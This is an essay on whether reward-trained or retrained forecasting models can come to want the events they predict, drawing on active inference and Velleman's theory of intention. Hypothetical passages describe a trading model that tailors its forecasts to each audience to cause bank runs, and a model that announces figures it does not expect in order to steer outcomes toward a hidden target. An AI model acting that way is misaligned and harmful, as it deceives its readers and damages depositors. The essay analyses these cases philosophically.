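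The chatbots were much better at predicting their own text. On its own responses, a chatbot gave its most likely next word an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the original models' averages were well below 0.7. Li and colleagues also collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common sequence of ten words or word pieces appeared in about 60 of a chatbot's 100 responses to a prompt. The same phrases recurred in the same order, with more varied text between them, as if the chatbot were following an outline. The original models did not show this pattern, even when Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that the two kinds of model produced similarly varied text overall.

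Li and colleagues suggest that this is part of what it takes to act. An agent carrying out a long plan has to rely on what it will do later, so it needs to make its own future predictable. A predictor of other people's text needs to preserve the uncertainty about what they will write. If this is right, acting well conflicts with predicting well, and developers might do better to combine separate models for the two.

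The chatbots only partly resemble a score maximiser. They do make something easier to predict, but it is their own text, and they were rewarded for responses that people liked rather than for accurate forecasts. The repeated phrases could also come from a narrow range of habits instead of planning. Li and colleagues found that a chatbot's internal state contained more information about its next few words than an original model's did. This fits with planning, but repetitive text is also easier to predict.

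Reward training therefore doesn't automatically give a model a stake in the events it forecasts. That depends on whether a forecast could have changed its own reward by changing the event:

| What the reward depends on | Could the forecast change the event? | What the training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about past bank runs | No | Matching the evidence |
| Whether raters like the forecast | Not in a way that affects the reward | Forecasts that please raters |
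| Accuracy about future runs, after publication | Yes | Accurate forecasts and predictable outcomes |
| Profits from bets on future runs, after publication | Yes | Runs |

A trading firm could use the last kind of training. Its model might learn to tailor its forecasts to each audience, and on the belief-guided version, that would be good evidence that the model wanted runs. But its developers would have trained it to cause runs, and its forecasts would only be a means of doing so.

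## Is wanting itself a kind of predicting?

The trading firm's model would need special training before anyone could plausibly say that it wanted bank runs. That claim assumes that prediction and desire are different, but two theories treat them as much more alike. According to one, the brain moves the body by predicting that the body is already where it is about to go. According to the other, an intention is a kind of expectation. If either is right, a pure predictor might already have most of what wanting requires.

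### How a prediction moves an arm

The first theory is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. It belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the difference between the two, called prediction error. The brain can do this by changing the prediction to fit the input, or by moving the body until the input fits the prediction.

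Suppose a woman's elbow is bent at 60 degrees and she is about to bend it to 90. According to *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012), her brain sends down a prediction of the signals her muscles would return if the elbow were already at 90, rather than a command to contract. Sensors in the muscles return the signals typical of 60, and the difference activates nerve cells in the spinal cord that make the muscle contract. The difference shrinks as the arm moves. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) explains that the net force is zero once the signals match, so the prediction works much like the temperature setting on a thermostat. Adams and colleagues say such a prediction should be "fulfilled" rather than "corrected".

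Whether the brain corrects a prediction or fulfils it depends on precision, the weight it gives to the prediction compared with the evidence. In a simplified version of the calculation, the brain's revised estimate of the elbow's angle is

w × 90 + (1 − w) × 60,

where w is the weight on the prediction. If w is 0.1, the estimate drops to 63 and there is little error left for movement to remove. If w is 0.9, the estimate stays at 87, and the arm has to move to close the gap. The two weights add up to one, so a prediction can gain weight only if the evidence loses it.

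### Preferences as expected observations

Most desires take more planning than bending an elbow. Newer versions of active inference therefore give the agent a list of the observations it prefers, in the form of probabilities. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), the preferences over a set of possible observations are

V(o) = Cat(C),

which means that the list C assigns a probability to each possible observation o. The agent compares plans partly by their risk, which measures how far the observations it predicts under a plan diverge from the ones it prefers. If Q(o) is the predicted probability of o under a plan, the usual measure of risk is the sum, over all the observations, of

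Q(o) ln(Q(o)/V(o)).

Suppose an agent in a cold cabin has a preference of 0.9 for feeling warm and 0.1 for feeling cold. It predicts warmth with probability 0.8 if it lights the fire, which gives a risk of about 0.04, and with probability 0.2 if it does nothing, which gives a risk of about 1.36. So it lights the fire, unless a second term in the calculation, which favours plans that reduce uncertainty, outweighs the difference.

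C has the form of a forecast, but the agent uses it as a target. Researchers can even fill it in from a reward function. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes how active inference researchers have done this by treating rewards from reinforcement learning as logarithms of preferred probabilities.

An agent can also have preferences about some observations and none about others. According to *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference*, the framework treats having no preferences about something as "liking whatever we predict will happen". A predictor could be said to want what it predicts in this sense, but such wanting would not help it choose between plans. V(o) would equal Q(o), so every logarithm would be ln 1 and the risk would be zero for every plan, whether it led to a bank run or prevented one.

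### The dark room

Andy Clark, a philosopher who helped develop predictive processing, argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which are positioned to cause actions. On this view, the same kind of state serves as both belief and desire. Wanting a glass of water is predicting that you are drinking it, and the resulting prediction error lasts until you drink.

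The best-known objection is the dark room problem. A dark, silent room is highly predictable, so a creature that aimed only to reduce prediction error should find one and stay there. Hunger wouldn't necessarily drive it out, because hunger is easy to predict too. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that attempts to solve the problem with predictive coding alone either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation.

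Friston replies that surprise depends on what the creature's model leads it to expect. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H(S), the average surprise of sensory states S, from H(S|m), their average surprise given a model m. People expect to be fed and in company, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise them. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark call such expectations optimistic predictions and say that some of the deepest, such as those about blood sugar, are innate and have high precision. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) add that reducing error over the long term favours exploring, which also leads the creature out of the room.

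These replies explain why someone would leave, but Sun and Firestone think the appeal to optimism reintroduces desire. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, they point out that what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. A feast with friends is an optimistic prediction for most people, but an ascetic might look forward to a day of solitary meditation.

They also raise the problem of pessimistic predictions, which bears on the bank model. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask her friends to watch her, and expecting a stock-market crash doesn't motivate an investor to cause one. If predicting an event were enough to motivate a person to bring it about, both would try to make their predictions come true.

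A defender could reply that these predictions aren't connected to the muscles in the right way. Van de Cruys and colleagues do say that precise predictions about the body are especially well suited to causing movement. This seems a fair answer about the investor, but it means that a prediction is a desire only if it also takes priority over the evidence and is connected to action. The bank model's forecasts meet neither condition.

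Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, doubt that one state can be both a prediction and a desire. A woman reaching for a mug has to represent both where her hand is and where she wants it to be. If a single prediction served as the goal, she would have to stop perceiving where her hand is until it arrived, yet people can watch a reach and correct it midway. Yon and colleagues also mention that people with addictions can crave a drug they expect not to enjoy.

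Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, think the dispute conflates two theories. The older theory explains action by optimistic predictions alone. In the newer one, the agent stores its beliefs about the world separately from its preferred outcomes. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but only ever encounters blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Its preferences guide its choices and don't change when its beliefs do, so Junker and colleagues conclude that they are desires, even though some researchers call them prior beliefs.

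I think this is right, and it removes most of the support active inference seemed to give to the idea that predictors want things by nature. The version of active inference that best explains choice gives the agent a separate set of preferences, which a pure predictor doesn't have.

### Expectations that make themselves true

The second theory is about intention, which the philosopher David Velleman defines as a belief that makes itself true, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*. The person holds the belief because she wants it to come true, and part of what she believes is that the belief works this way. A man who intends to walk to work expects to walk, and he walks partly because he expects it. According to a 1992 review of Velleman's 1989 book *Practical Reflection*, this definition rests on his view that people can get true beliefs by fitting their beliefs to the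 facts or the facts to their beliefs, and that they get self-knowledge mainly in the second way.

Such expectations leave a person unusually free in what to conclude. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that a person may be able to affirm any of several incompatible claims correctly, because whichever one he affirms will come true. The man would be right whether he concluded "I'll walk" or "I'll take the bus". The newspaper in the bank-run example was in a similar position, since a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would have been accurate once printed.

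Paul Grice objected that treating intentions as beliefs of this kind looks like licensed wishful thinking. A student who believes she will pass an exam because she wants to pass is fooling herself, and it would be odd if the same reasoning became acceptable whenever the belief was about her own actions. The natural reply is that wishful thinking is bad because wishing doesn't make things true, whereas these beliefs help make themselves true. Antill (2016) even argues in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* that when a belief would make itself true, we ought to believe whatever would be best if true. But the reply works only if the belief really can help make itself true, and a smoker who has failed to quit six times has good reason to doubt that expecting to quit will be enough.

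Whatever the answer to Grice, Velleman's definition of intention already includes a desire, so it doesn't turn a self-fulfilling prediction into a desire. The definition needs this because a prediction can fulfil itself without being an intention. An insomniac who expects to lie awake may be kept awake by worrying about it, but he doesn't intend to lie awake and would much rather sleep. A bank model whose forecast sets off a run likewise makes its prediction come true without intending to, but unlike the insomniac, it doesn't want anything.

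Other philosophers distinguish intending from predicting even more sharply. Philip Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, holds that intending to do something involves believing one will do it, but that the intention isn't the belief. Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul deny that intending requires this belief.

Velleman's theory helps distinguish between two newspapers that print the same number. An editor might know that 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate, and print 0.1 because she wants the bank to survive. Her forecast would then be close to an intention in Velleman's sense. Another newspaper might arrive at 0.1 only because it started with a low number and kept correcting it. Nothing in that process suggests that anyone wanted the bank to survive.

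### What gives way, the forecast or the world?

Both theories suggest that a prediction works as a desire when the system holds it fixed and changes the world to match it. The bank model instead changes its prediction to match the world. If deposits return on Friday, its forecast falls from 0.7 to perhaps 0.1, and nothing in the model works to get depositors back into the queue.

Resistance to contrary evidence is therefore a mark of desire, but it isn't enough by itself. A barometer jammed at "Storm" gives the same reading in good weather. That reading may even keep boats in harbour, but the barometer doesn't want them to stay there. The elbow differs from the jammed barometer because a mismatch sets off movement that reduces the mismatch. A thermostat works the same way, so this kind of correction isn't enough for desire either.

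Desires also change in response to some kinds of evidence. Junker and colleagues report an example of Klein's about a woman who drinks water whenever she is thirsty. If "when I am thirsty, I drink water" is a prediction that drives her to drink, she must keep it even when she is thirsty and sees that she isn't drinking. Otherwise she would conclude that she doesn't drink when thirsty. Yet she should abandon it as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated. An exception could cover this case, but she would need others for every situation she might meet. It is simpler to say that she wants to drink, which is why noticing that she isn't drinking gives her a reason to act, and that learning the water would harm her gives her a reason to stop wanting it.

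Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that some goals resist evidence better than others, and don't think the line between goals and beliefs is fixed. In their example, a child's view of herself as brilliant at maths works as a goal for her. She then discovers that she isn't that good and lowers her expectations, and what was like a goal becomes more like a belief. This seems plausible, but the expectation was like a goal only while it led her to do something, such as practise. The bank model's forecasts never lead it to do anything comparable.

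### A model that learns from its own effects

The hard case is a model whose developers retrain it on data that its own forecasts have altered. In the bank-run example, the chance of a run was 0.3 if the newspaper printed nothing, so an unpublished forecast of 0.7 would be wrong by 0.4. Once printed, the same forecast was wrong by less than 0.02, because readers' reactions raised the chance of a run to 0.718. Repeated updating then raised the forecast to 0.9, where the error disappeared. The fit improved mostly because the world changed, since the chance of a run ended 0.6 higher than it would have been with no forecast, while the forecast rose by only 0.2.

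This looks a little like the elbow moving to its predicted position, but the two respond differently to a disturbance. Suppose the central bank promises to lend the bank money, so that a forecast of 0.9 is now followed by a run only half the time. Retraining will lower the forecast. But if someone pushes the woman's arm down, the prediction stays at 90 degrees and her muscles push back. For the newspaper's model to want a run, it would have to respond to a fall in the chance of a run by doing something to raise that chance again, instead of merely lowering its forecast.

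To do this, the model would need a target separate from the number it announces. Suppose its target is a 0.7 chance of a bank run with each of the two earlier audiences. It must then announce about 0.83 to the trusting depositors and about 0.17 to the contrarians. In both cases its private expectation of 0.7 is correct and its announcement is wrong. A predictor that held its expectation fixed and used its announcements to make the world match would usually have to announce something other than what it expected.

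Such a target would be harder to detect if it were 0.5, because the model would then announce 0.5 to both audiences, as an honest forecaster would. Investigators could tell the two apart only after the readers changed. If the trusting depositors became as anxious as in the earlier example, the honest forecaster would raise its forecast to 0.75, while the model with the target would lower its forecast to about 0.33 to keep the chance at 0.5.

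If the model chose its announcements using information about their effects, defending a target in this way would be good evidence of wanting on the belief-guided version of the action-based theory. Without that information, the model might only be regulating the chance of a run as a thermostat regulates temperature. The function version would also require that selection or learning had given some state in the model the function of keeping that chance at its target.

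Retraining might create such a target by accident. The closest example is a simulated agent, described by Sajid and colleagues in 2021, that learns its preferences by counting what it has observed. Junker and colleagues compare it to a visitor in a village with one restaurant. He orders at random and keeps a tally, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and starts ordering it more. Each order adds to the tally, and he eventually concludes that he is someone who enjoys spaghetti. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles.

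A similar agent in a city with many bank runs might learn to seek out bank runs. But its designers would have given it a list of preferences and a way to choose plans that satisfy them, so experience would only have to fill in the list. The newspaper's model has no such list, and retraining changes only how it maps the bank's figures to a probability. A much larger model might develop something that worked like a list of preferences, but a drop in its error on altered data wouldn't show that it had.

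If developers retrain a model only once a year, its forecasts stay fixed for a year because of their timetable, which would preserve a forecast of 0.1 just as well as one of 0.9. A critic might still call this a degree of resistance, because a model that prints 0.9 all year keeps pulling readers towards a run. But if readers stopped panicking in March, the model would go on printing 0.9 until the next retraining without doing anything to make them panic again.
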